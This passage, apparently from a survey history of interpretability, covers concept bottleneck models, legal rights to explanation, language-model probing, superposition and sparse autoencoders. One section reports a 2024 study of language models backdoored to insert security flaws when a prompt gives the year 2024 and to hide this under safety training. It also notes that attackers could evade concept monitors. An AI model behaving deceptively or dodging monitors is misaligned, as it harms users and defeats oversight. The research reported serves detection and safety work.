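In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds of each species onto one type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds and the joint model 48.2 per cent. A concept such as "black wing" occurs in many species, and therefore on many backgrounds, so the background is less useful for predicting it.

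### Correcting one concept

Because f receives only the concept scores, a person can change one score and recalculate the answer. Suppose a bottleneck version of the animal classifier uses these formulas:

- zebra = 4 × striped + maned
- lion = 3 × maned − 2 × striped

A zebra stands in deep shade, and the first stage gives it 0.1 for "striped" and 0.9 for "maned". The zebra score is 1.3 and the lion score is 2.5, so the answer is "lion". Someone who can see the stripes changes the "striped" value to 1. The zebra score rises to 4.9 and the lion score falls to 0.7, so the answer changes to "zebra".

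Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the correct labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, but only several together made a large difference. No radiologist took part, and Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic, partly because the simulated expert never made a mistake.

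Editing the concepts that a bottleneck model predicts can change its answer. Probes do not offer the same control. A probe may find a direction that predicts "bone spur", but Koh and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only this concept changes. A network can also be trained to predict concepts alongside its answer. One such network misidentified only 16.2 per cent of the birds, fewer than any bottleneck model, but editing its predicted concepts cannot change its answer, because the answer does not depend on them.

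Corrections worked best in the independently trained models, whose second stage had learned from correct concept labels. But in a joint knee model with λ reduced to 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones slightly increased the error.

### Leakage

Correcting a concept's score can make the answer worse if the second stage has learned to use that score for something besides the concept. Suppose the first stage gives zebras a "striped" score of 0.7 and tigers a score of 1. A reader would take both scores to mean "striped", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the two animals apart. Researchers call this leakage. If someone corrects a zebra's 0.7 to 1, the answer changes from "zebra" to "tiger".

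In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by building knee models with only one concept each. They compared these models with a predictor given the concept's correct label instead of an X-ray. If the concept unit carries only the concept, the model should do no better than this predictor.

| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
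|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Correct labels | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with a single concept did nearly as well as one with all ten, and far better than the correct label for that concept would have allowed. This is strong evidence of leakage, because the extra information could reach the second stage only through the unit named for that concept. Towell and Shavlik had assumed that the named units in their knowledge-based networks would keep their meanings during training. Joint training penalises changes in meaning, but the penalty evidently did not prevent them here.

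The sequential and independent models stayed close to the predictor given correct labels, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only way to get the intended benefits of bottleneck models. Even these models sometimes did slightly better than the predictor given correct labels, with errors of 0.61 and 0.65 against 0.70 for one concept. A score between two categories can carry more information than the category itself. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues also argued in 2021 that concept scores carry information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious remedies do not fully remove it.

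Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heatmaps for the bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in independently trained models. This is weaker evidence because heatmaps can be unreliable, and Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods may be unsuited to the purpose. It is still worth taking seriously because Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attribute labels in the training data, so a network could predict leg colour from anything that revealed the species.

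### What the repairs cost

Independent training does not reward leakage, but its error rate on the birds was 24 per cent instead of 19.9. Koh and colleagues also tried a joint model whose second stage received probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unrestricted scores. Corrections worked better in this model, but the error rate rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

If the concept list is incomplete, engineers can add a direct connection from the image to the answer to carry information the concepts miss. But that connection may also carry information about bone spurs, so correcting the "bone spur" unit no longer fully determines how bone spurs affect the answer.

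Leakage is easier when there are many concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which random words worked about as well as sensible concepts. This can happen when each concept unit is a weighted sum of activations from an ordinary network. If one unit calculates A + B and another A − B, the final layer can recover both A and B, whatever the units are called. With enough units, it can reconstruct most of the original network's activations and use those instead of the concepts.

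A common fix is therefore to limit how many concepts contribute to each answer. De Santis and colleagues count the concepts needed to make up 95 per cent of the total contribution to a class score. If five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 10 and the first three make up 9.6, so the count is three. A stricter limit also makes explanations shorter and easier to read, but it reduces accuracy.

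The limit doesn't help if the labels reveal the class. One earlier system assigned each concept to particular classes and labelled it only on images from those classes, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the class. Using only one or two concepts per answer, the system came close to an ordinary network's accuracy on the birds, even when the concepts were random words. When De Santis and colleagues changed it to label every concept across all the images, accuracy dropped substantially.

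### Who writes the list?

Someone also has to choose the concepts and label the images. Kumar and colleagues needed at least 1,000 examples for each face attribute. They collected over 125,000 labels in a month for less than $5,000, accepting only labels that three workers agreed on. Labelling 112 attributes separately in each of the 11,788 bird photographs would take about 1.3 million decisions, and X-rays have to be labelled by a radiologist. Koh and colleagues argue that labelling can still be worth the expense in medicine, where asking a doctor to add notes to an existing scan may cost less than scanning another patient.

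Starting in 2023, several groups asked language models to propose the concepts. An engineer might ask a language model what distinguishes one bird species from another, then use a second model that connects text with images to find each proposed concept in the photographs. This removes most of the human labour, but the language model may propose concepts that nobody can see in the images. For photographs of skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that the proposals included "warm to the touch" and "medical report", which did not appear in the data.

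They took the concepts from a trained network instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, on an ordinary image classifier.
2. Show a language model that accepts images ten pictures that strongly activate a direction and ten that do not, and ask it to name the concept.
3. Have the same model mark the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 pictures.
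4. Train a concept bottleneck model on these labels.

The third step is needed because a name is only a guess about what a direction represents. Training new units on pictures that show the named concept ties those units to the name rather than to the original direction. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $45 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

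The table gives accuracy in per cent when an average of five concepts accounted for 95 per cent of each class score. The method in the second row labels images by comparing them with text. The method in the third row uses an object detector to label every image, without assigning concepts to classes.

| Source of concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
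| Language model, text matching | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| Language model, object detector | 69.1 | 64.6 | Too expensive to run |
| The network's own directions | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |

Concepts from the network gave the best results on all three tasks and came within three to seven points of the ordinary network. One likely reason is that the network had already learned to use these distinctions, while a language model proposes concepts without evidence of which ones will matter. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts' source, because the methods also labelled their images differently.

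Some of the resulting explanations are easy to follow. The classes "modem" and "radio" shared concepts for antennas and ports, and the model told them apart mainly by indicator lights and control knobs. In another case, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in a skin lesion and predicted basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. Setting that one concept to zero produced the correct diagnosis.

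Leakage persisted. On the birds, once ten or more concepts contributed to each answer, random words did about as well as the real concepts. De Santis and colleagues also note that only the final layer of a bottleneck model is readable. The stage that detects "ovoid nests" is still an ordinary network, and they know of no systematic way to check that it detects the nests rather than something that usually appears with them, just as Farhadi's wheel classifier could detect metal instead of wheels.

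## Which communities took up the search, and why did they work apart?

Most of the work on heatmaps, concept vectors and bottleneck models came from researchers who studied image classifiers. From about 2015, lawyers, a military research agency, language researchers and people worried about dangerous AI also took an interest in how networks reach their answers. These groups wanted different kinds of explanation and published in different places, and some did not know about each other's work.

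### The right to an explanation

In April 2016 the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, as the refusal of a loan might. There are exceptions, such as when the person has consented. Even then, they can usually contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

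In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued that the law would "effectively create" a right to an explanation. They pointed to Articles 13 and 14, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in algorithmic decisions. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that someone could ask whether belonging to a minority makes a loan less likely. Neural networks, they thought, were perhaps the hardest models to explain.

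Legal scholars disagreed about whether a right to explanation existed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, found only a limited "right to be informed". *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) points out that the right to obtain an explanation appears in Recital 71 but not in Article 22. Recitals give the reasons for a law but are not themselves law. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, accepted that no single provision is called a right to explanation, but they denied that the right was "illusory" and based it on Articles 13 to 15.

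In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation. The company that made the assessment can't just hand over the algorithm, but must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

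*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) similarly recommends explanations that do not depend on a system's internal logic. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved their loan if their income had been €35,000 instead of €30,000.

The ruling largely settles that people have a right to some explanation, but providing one doesn't require searching hidden units for concepts, because credit data already come with names such as "income". The law's rules on discrimination may be a better reason to look inside the network. Goodman and Flaxman note that removing race from the data doesn't prevent a model from using it indirectly, because a postcode can reveal it. An applicant who learned that a different postcode would have changed the decision still wouldn't know whether the network had inferred their race. A probe or a concept activation vector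 could help test that.

### Explanations for soldiers and analysts

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and published a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the following August. The research ran from May 2017 to 2021. In slides with the same title as the call, Gunning (2017), who managed the programme, listed questions a user might ask, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The user might be an intelligence analyst deciding whether to act on a system's recommendation.

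DARPA funded eleven teams to develop explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. One of the eleven, at Oregon State University, received $6.5 million. DARPA expected some teams to build models that were readable from the start, and others to build deep networks that gave explanations with their predictions. It also wanted simple models that imitated a black box, as TREPAN had done in the 1990s.

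Concepts were a small part of this work. Some teams used Network Dissection to label the units of image classifiers and image generators, while others worked on saliency maps, robots that explained their actions, and systems that answered questions about videos.

The programme's researchers tested explanations on about 12,700 people, about 1,900 of them under supervision, while others in the field often judged explanations by eye. The programme produced no universal method, because a doctor needs to explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague than to a patient. The psychology team described how explanation works but could not turn its theories into a working computer model. DARPA had assumed that more accurate systems would be harder to explain, but some teams found that training a system to explain itself also improved its performance.

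### Quotation marks and film reviews

Language researchers had their own reasons to look inside networks. They already had a detailed vocabulary for what a network might learn, such as "noun" and "past tense", and large collections of text that linguists had labelled.

In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues at Stanford trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux operating system. Like Elman's network, these carried information forward as they read. One memory cell was active only inside quotation marks. The activation of another changed steadily along each line, which could help the network predict when the line would end. In the networks trained on code, some cells tracked comments or how deeply blocks of code were nested. Karpathy estimated in a blog post that about 5 per cent of the cells were interpretable.

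Two years later, Alec Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then used its activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They found that using one unit alone, the "sentiment neuron", they could classify 92.3 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.9 per cent using all 4,096. When they fixed this unit at a high or low value during text generation, the network wrote positive or negative reviews.

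Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest examined the same network in 2019 and found that removing the sentiment neuron barely affected how well a classifier could detect sentiment. A classifier that used 100 random units did better than one that used the sentiment neuron alone. These results show that many other units also carry information about sentiment, so the name "sentiment neuron" is misleading if it suggests that the network stored sentiment in one place. They are compatible with Radford's experiment, which is still good evidence that the unit influences what the network writes.

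### Did the network learn grammar, or did the probe?

Looking for single cells was slow, so from about 2016 many language researchers instead trained probes to predict parts of speech, sentence length and grammatical structure from a network's activations.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for whole sentence diagrams, in which each word is attached to the word it depends on. In "the striped cat slept", "striped" is attached to "cat" and "cat" to "slept", so "striped" is one step from "cat" and two from "slept". Their probe learned a matrix B, a grid of weights that transforms the activation vectors, to make this quantity match the number of steps between words i and j:

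distance = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the two words' activation vectors, and the double bars mean the length of the vector inside them. The probe recovered much of the structure of sentence diagrams from two language models, ELMo and BERT.

Probes could also succeed without extracting the answers from the network, because a probe is itself a trained model and may learn them from its own training examples. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that many badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones.

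Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in 2019, which they called a control task. In the real task, the probe predicts each word's part of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence, so "cat" might always be 7 and "ran" always 30. The network cannot have learned these labels, because the researchers invented them afterwards. The probe can do well only by memorising which label goes with which word. The selectivity of a probe is:

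selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang compared two probes on one layer of ELMo, and both identified about 97 per cent of the parts of speech correctly. On the control task, the linear probe scored about 71 per cent and the probe with a hidden layer about 93 per cent. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's two scores, was therefore about 26 points for the linear probe and about 4 points for the other. The probe with a hidden layer could have got almost the same score by memorising words, so its 97 per cent is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

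Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second, so it was unclear which layer represented parts of speech better.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that anyone measuring how much information a layer contains should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. By that standard, though, a network's activations can never contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself. Their argument is correct about the amount of information, but most researchers wanted to know whether the network had made grammar easy to read from its activations, and selectivity is more useful for that.

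Neither approach shows whether the network uses grammar. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 by removing a property, such as part of speech, from a language model's activations and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on the property. Kim and colleagues had used TCAV to address the same problem in image classifiers.

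### How "mechanistic" got its name

In 2018, language researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, on analysing and interpreting neural networks that process language. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language and computing. In 2020, the ACL added interpretability to the programme of its main conference.

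Researchers elsewhere in machine learning paid little attention to this work. At one leading machine-learning conference in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any ACL conference. These researchers mostly used "interpretability" to mean saliency maps for photographs.

Some vision researchers were already studying units rather than heatmaps, and many of them published in *Distill*, an online journal that Chris Olah and Shan Carter launched in 2017. Its articles were web pages with interactive diagrams, so readers could browse pictures for hundreds of units instead of the few that fit in a printed paper. *Feature Visualization* and the study of CLIP's Spider-Man unit both appeared there. The editors stopped publishing new work in 2021, partly because of burnout.

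Between March 2020 and April 2021, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a series in *Distill* about circuits, which are groups of units and the weights that connect them. One circuit in an image classifier detected cars by combining units for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights made the car unit respond most when windows were at the top and wheels at the bottom. Researchers could therefore use the weights to see how the network combined parts into a car, which they could not learn from a label or a heatmap.

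Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which had by then failed several tests. Later definitions compared it to reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates without its source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the approach new and important within computer vision.

### Two groups studying the same models

In 2021 several of the circuits researchers moved to Anthropic, a new AI company, and began studying language models. Their best-known early finding was the induction head, a mechanism that continues repeated patterns. Given "A B A B A", the model finds an earlier "A" and predicts the "B" that followed it. The mechanism involves at least two attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier words to use.

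Many newcomers joined this work because they feared advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and hoped understanding such systems would reduce the risk. Some had no background in machine learning. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which began in 2021, was an important way into the field. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave millions of dollars in research grants.

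Until mid-2023, this community shared most of its findings on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members advised against publishing because they feared that better understanding would help companies build dangerous systems faster. Many language researchers did not know this community existed, and its members may have taken the researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

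When they began publishing at academic conferences, the newcomers drew complaints from language researchers that they were rediscovering old results. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the example of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A popular guide credited the method to a 2022 paper, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

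According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. Both sides have a point, because many of the methods were old, but language researchers had mostly described single attention heads, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact.

Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral observers, because they belong to the older language group by their own test, which assigns researchers to a community by their professional networks. They also cite their own papers among the work that preceded the newcomers'. Even so, they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular and want the groups to work together. Saphra has since co-written the survey by Barez and colleagues, which treats both traditions as part of one history.

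The word "mechanistic" has become less precise as the groups have mixed. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of it: research that identifies causes inside a network, any research on a network's internals, work by members of Olah's community, and all interpretability research. They suggest that students and grant applicants have good reasons to adopt a fashionable label. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deliberately use the word broadly enough to include earlier work on language and vision.

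### What publication counts can show

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for several of the field's names.

| Search term | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 |

The first term had only two results for 2017 and 22 for 2018, so its rapid growth began after the GDPR and DARPA's programme had drawn attention to the subject. Neither necessarily caused that growth, since the use of deep networks was also increasing quickly.

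The table's 2024 figures, in which explainable AI is 85 times as large as mechanistic interpretability, are misleading because the database omits blogs and forums, where much of the mechanistic work appeared. The search also misses papers that study internal mechanisms without using the term "mechanistic interpretability". Searches for that term in other databases had the opposite problem, because they also returned medical papers that had nothing to do with the inside of a network.

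These figures show how quickly each label spread through academic publishing. They do not measure the search for concepts, because a paper on probes or concept bottleneck models may use neither label, and most papers on explainable AI may have nothing to do with concepts.

### From users' trust to hidden behaviour

DARPA wanted to help users decide when to trust a system, so an explanation had to make sense to an analyst or a soldier. Safety researchers were more worried that a model could behave well during testing and badly afterwards. A specialist checking for this doesn't need an explanation that the public can follow, but the check has to reveal something that the model's answers do not.

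Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to behave this way. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against prompts designed to provoke it often taught the models to hide it better.

In a follow-up study, linear probes could predict from the activations whether the behaviour would appear. Given one prompt that triggered it and one that did not, the probe scored the first higher more than 99 per cent of the time. The probes detected the behaviour but did not remove it. Researchers had earlier used probes to look for parts of speech, and were now using them to look for signs of planned misbehaviour. Because the researchers had planted this behaviour themselves, it may have been easier to detect than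 one that arose by accident.

In their survey of methods up to mid-2026, Barez and colleagues leave open whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Many researchers share the assumption that it does, which Barez and colleagues call "largely untested". To test it, researchers would have to show that looking inside a model helps with a practical task, such as detecting deception, and that other methods could not do the task just as well.

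Barez and colleagues expect internal analysis to remain necessary in the near term, because it can reveal failures that tests of behaviour miss. They also describe how it could make people less safe. A monitor that watches for a dangerous concept may stop working on unfamiliar inputs without warning, and attackers who know what it detects can try to avoid it. Researchers often study a simpler copy of a model because the original is too complicated, and failing to find deception in the copy doesn't rule it out in the original.

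They therefore recommend combining this kind of analysis with other safeguards. They also advise estimating how much safety the same money would buy elsewhere before spending heavily on it.

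## What happened when the network supplied the concepts?

Network Dissection, TCAV and most concept bottleneck models depend on concepts that people supply, so they cannot reveal one that nobody thought of. To find out how a classifier recognises basketball, for example, an analyst would probably test "ball" and "hoop". When Ghorbani and colleagues used a program to collect candidate concepts, the most important one was the players' jerseys. They checked 50 training photographs for that class and found a jersey in 48.

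### Grouping pieces of pictures

Their method, ACE, makes its own sets of concept pictures for TCAV:

1. Take about 50 photographs of one class and cut each into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Do this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 patches per photograph, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. Enlarge each patch to the size of a normal input and record the network's activations for it.
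3. Group patches with similar activations and discard any that fit their group poorly.
4. Calculate a TCAV score for each group.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes in Inception V3 and asked 30 people to judge the resulting groups. When shown six images, people picked out the one that didn't belong 99 per cent of the time for ACE's groups and 97 per cent for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less when asked to describe a group in one word, with an average of 56 per cent choosing the most common word or a synonym.

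The researchers also pasted patches from a class's four most important groups at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80 per cent of these collages correctly. This is good evidence that the network used the patches and, for these classes, hardly needed them in the right arrangement.

ACE puts each patch in only one group, even if the patch shows a wheel standing on grass. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, allowed mixtures instead. They cut random rectangles from the photographs, put the activations for each one in a row of a table A, and looked for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

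A ≈ UWᵀ

W contains the concept directions, and U contains the amount of each concept in each rectangle. Neither may contain negative numbers, so concepts can only add to each other. If "wheel" is (2, 0, 1) and "grass" is (0, 1, 1), a rectangle with activations (4, 3, 5) is two parts wheel and three parts grass.

In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two concepts that CRAFT identified as most influential in this classification were dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when they clear snow.

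Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a network's answers. Participants studied images with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new images. The table shows their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

| Task | Best heatmap method | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
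| Huskies and wolves, with a biased classifier | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Types of leaf | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Two species of fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped people a great deal with the wolves, but it was barely better than heatmaps for the leaves. With the foxes, people did worse using CRAFT than they did with no explanation. Fel and colleagues had chosen the foxes to represent complicated failures, which are often the ones users most want explained.

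### Three features in two units

ACE and CRAFT look for directions because single units are often polysemantic, like the earlier one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. A leading explanation for such units is superposition. According to this hypothesis, which researchers at Anthropic developed in 2022, a network can represent more features than a layer has units by giving them overlapping directions. (In this work, a "feature" is a property that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it.)

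Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, whose activations can be negative, and three features to store. It can point them in directions 120 degrees apart:

- Stripes: (0.5, 0.87)
- Wheels: (−1, 0)
- Writing: (0.5, −0.87)

Unit A is positive for both stripes and writing, so someone studying only that unit would call it polysemantic. But a later layer can still distinguish the features. To measure "stripes", it multiplies the activations by the stripes direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The table shows the resulting value for each feature.

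| Features present | Activations (A, B) | Stripes | Wheels | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes and writing | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network represents a feature perfectly when it is the only one present. With two present, each appears at half strength, and with all three, they cancel out. Superposition is therefore useful only if few features are present at once.

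*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) proposes measuring the interaction between two features by multiplying the overlap of their directions by how often they occur together and by the average product of their strengths when they do. The overlap between any two directions here is −0.5. If stripes and writing occur together at full strength in 1 per cent of inputs, the interaction is −0.5 × 0.01 × 1 = −0.005. At 50 per cent, it would be −0.25. Costa and Tolooshams also point out that some overlap reflects real relationships, such as those between days of the week, so it isn't always a drawback.

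### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is correct, researchers need a way to recover the directions from the activations alone. Neuroscientists had worked on a similar problem. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small patterns from which they could rebuild any patch of a natural photograph by adding a few together. The patterns they found resembled those that activate cells in the brain's primary visual cortex. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to this work, known as sparse coding, and to related methods in signal processing.

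A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's activations, x:

z = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first line calculates the strength, zᵢ, of each feature. The second rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's direction, a column of W_d, by its strength and adding the results. The loss penalises bad reconstructions and, through λ, large total strengths. There are usually many more features than units, but most features have zero strength for any one input.

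In the example with three features, the activations (1, 0) could mean one part stripes and one part writing, or two parts stripes, two parts writing and one part wheels, since the extra amounts cancel. Both reconstructions are exact, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the first and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so training favours the simpler one.

Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without making the description simpler. Another common design, called Top-k, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

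Vision researchers had been solving almost the same problem. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed that ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders all approximate a matrix of activations by multiplying amounts by directions, but with different constraints on the amounts and directions. The table gives results for the image classifier ResNet-50, where lower numbers are better.

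| Method | Restriction | Reconstruction error | Change when the images change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering (ACE) | One concept per activation vector | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Principal components (as Elman used) | Directions at right angles | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Factorisation (CRAFT) | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Few features active at once | Not compared | Not compared |

Principal components gave the most accurate reconstructions but changed most when the researchers used a different set of images, which is a flaw if they are meant to be the network's own concepts. In practice, ACE and CRAFT differ from sparse autoencoders mainly in scale. They make a short list of concepts for each class, while a sparse autoencoder makes one long list for everything that passes through a layer.

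### How a feature gets its name

Training produces numbered directions without names. A person can name feature 4,217 by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. This takes too long for thousands of features, so in 2023 researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the units of an older model, GPT-2.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used a typical version of this procedure. They showed a language model up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model saw only the description and had to predict which of 100 other passages would activate the feature. Half of those passages did, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

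A vague name can score well on such a test. Suppose a feature responds only to tennis and the model labels it "sport". The 50 passages that don't activate the feature are chosen at random, so few of them will be about any sport, and "sport" will score nearly as well as "tennis".

A feature found by searching for a concept may also respond to other things, so the concept can be a poor name for it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give an example in which every tiger activates features 1, 2 and 4, but feature 4 also responds to cars. A search for features that match "tiger" will find feature 4, but "tiger" would be the wrong name for it.

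### From small models to Claude

In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and found that the features were easier to interpret than the models' units. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported similar results the same year for a one-layer model. The features this second group found included one for DNA sequences and one for legal language.

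In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic moved beyond such small models, which might have been unusually simple, and extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers held this feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. That year, OpenAI also trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations.

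The bridge experiment is stronger evidence than a list of matching passages, because changing the feature changed what the model wrote. But the researchers picked that feature from millions, so we can learn little from the experiment about a typical feature.

### Different lists from the same network

Features found by a smaller autoencoder often split in a larger one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "bank" that becomes separate features for investment banks and river banks. If a network had one correct list of features, the larger autoencoder should instead keep the features the smaller one found and add the ones it missed.

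Absorption is a more awkward problem. A feature for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" because the autoencoder also has a feature for "short", whose direction already includes part of "starts with S". The general feature's name then looks right on its strongest examples, but anyone who uses the feature to detect words starting with S will miss some.

Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders do not find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of basic features. In one test, they moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some added new information, while others were more specific versions of features already there. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions learned by the first. It broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". How specific the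 features are therefore depends partly on how many the researcher sets the autoencoder to learn.

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model, changing only the random starting weights. Two of these autoencoders shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Barez and colleagues report that common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot, and that broad groups of related features may be more stable than single ones. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had found something similar in NETtalk in 1987, when networks with different weights produced the same groupings.

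These results are a serious problem for calling the list "the network's concepts". They matter less when a researcher has changed one feature and seen the expected effect, because that effect is real even if another autoencoder would have missed the feature.

AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compared ways to detect a concept in text and to make a model write about it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive with simpler methods at either task. Asking the model worked best for making it write about a concept. For detection, the best method was the same difference of averages that Wenkmann and Garreau recommend for calculating a CAV.

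Defenders of sparse autoencoders had two main replies. Dana Arad and colleagues argued that researchers had been steering with the wrong features, because a feature that responds to a concept in the input may have little influence on the output. Selecting features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Kenny Peng and colleagues replied that autoencoders are for discovering concepts nobody has listed, whereas AxBench tests concepts that are already known. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend probes and other supervised methods when the concept is already known. The second reply is reasonable, but if autoencoders are for discovery, it is more important to know whether the concepts they discover are real.

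### Sensible names for random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation vector had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 feature directions from a list of 3,200. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct list length and number of active features.

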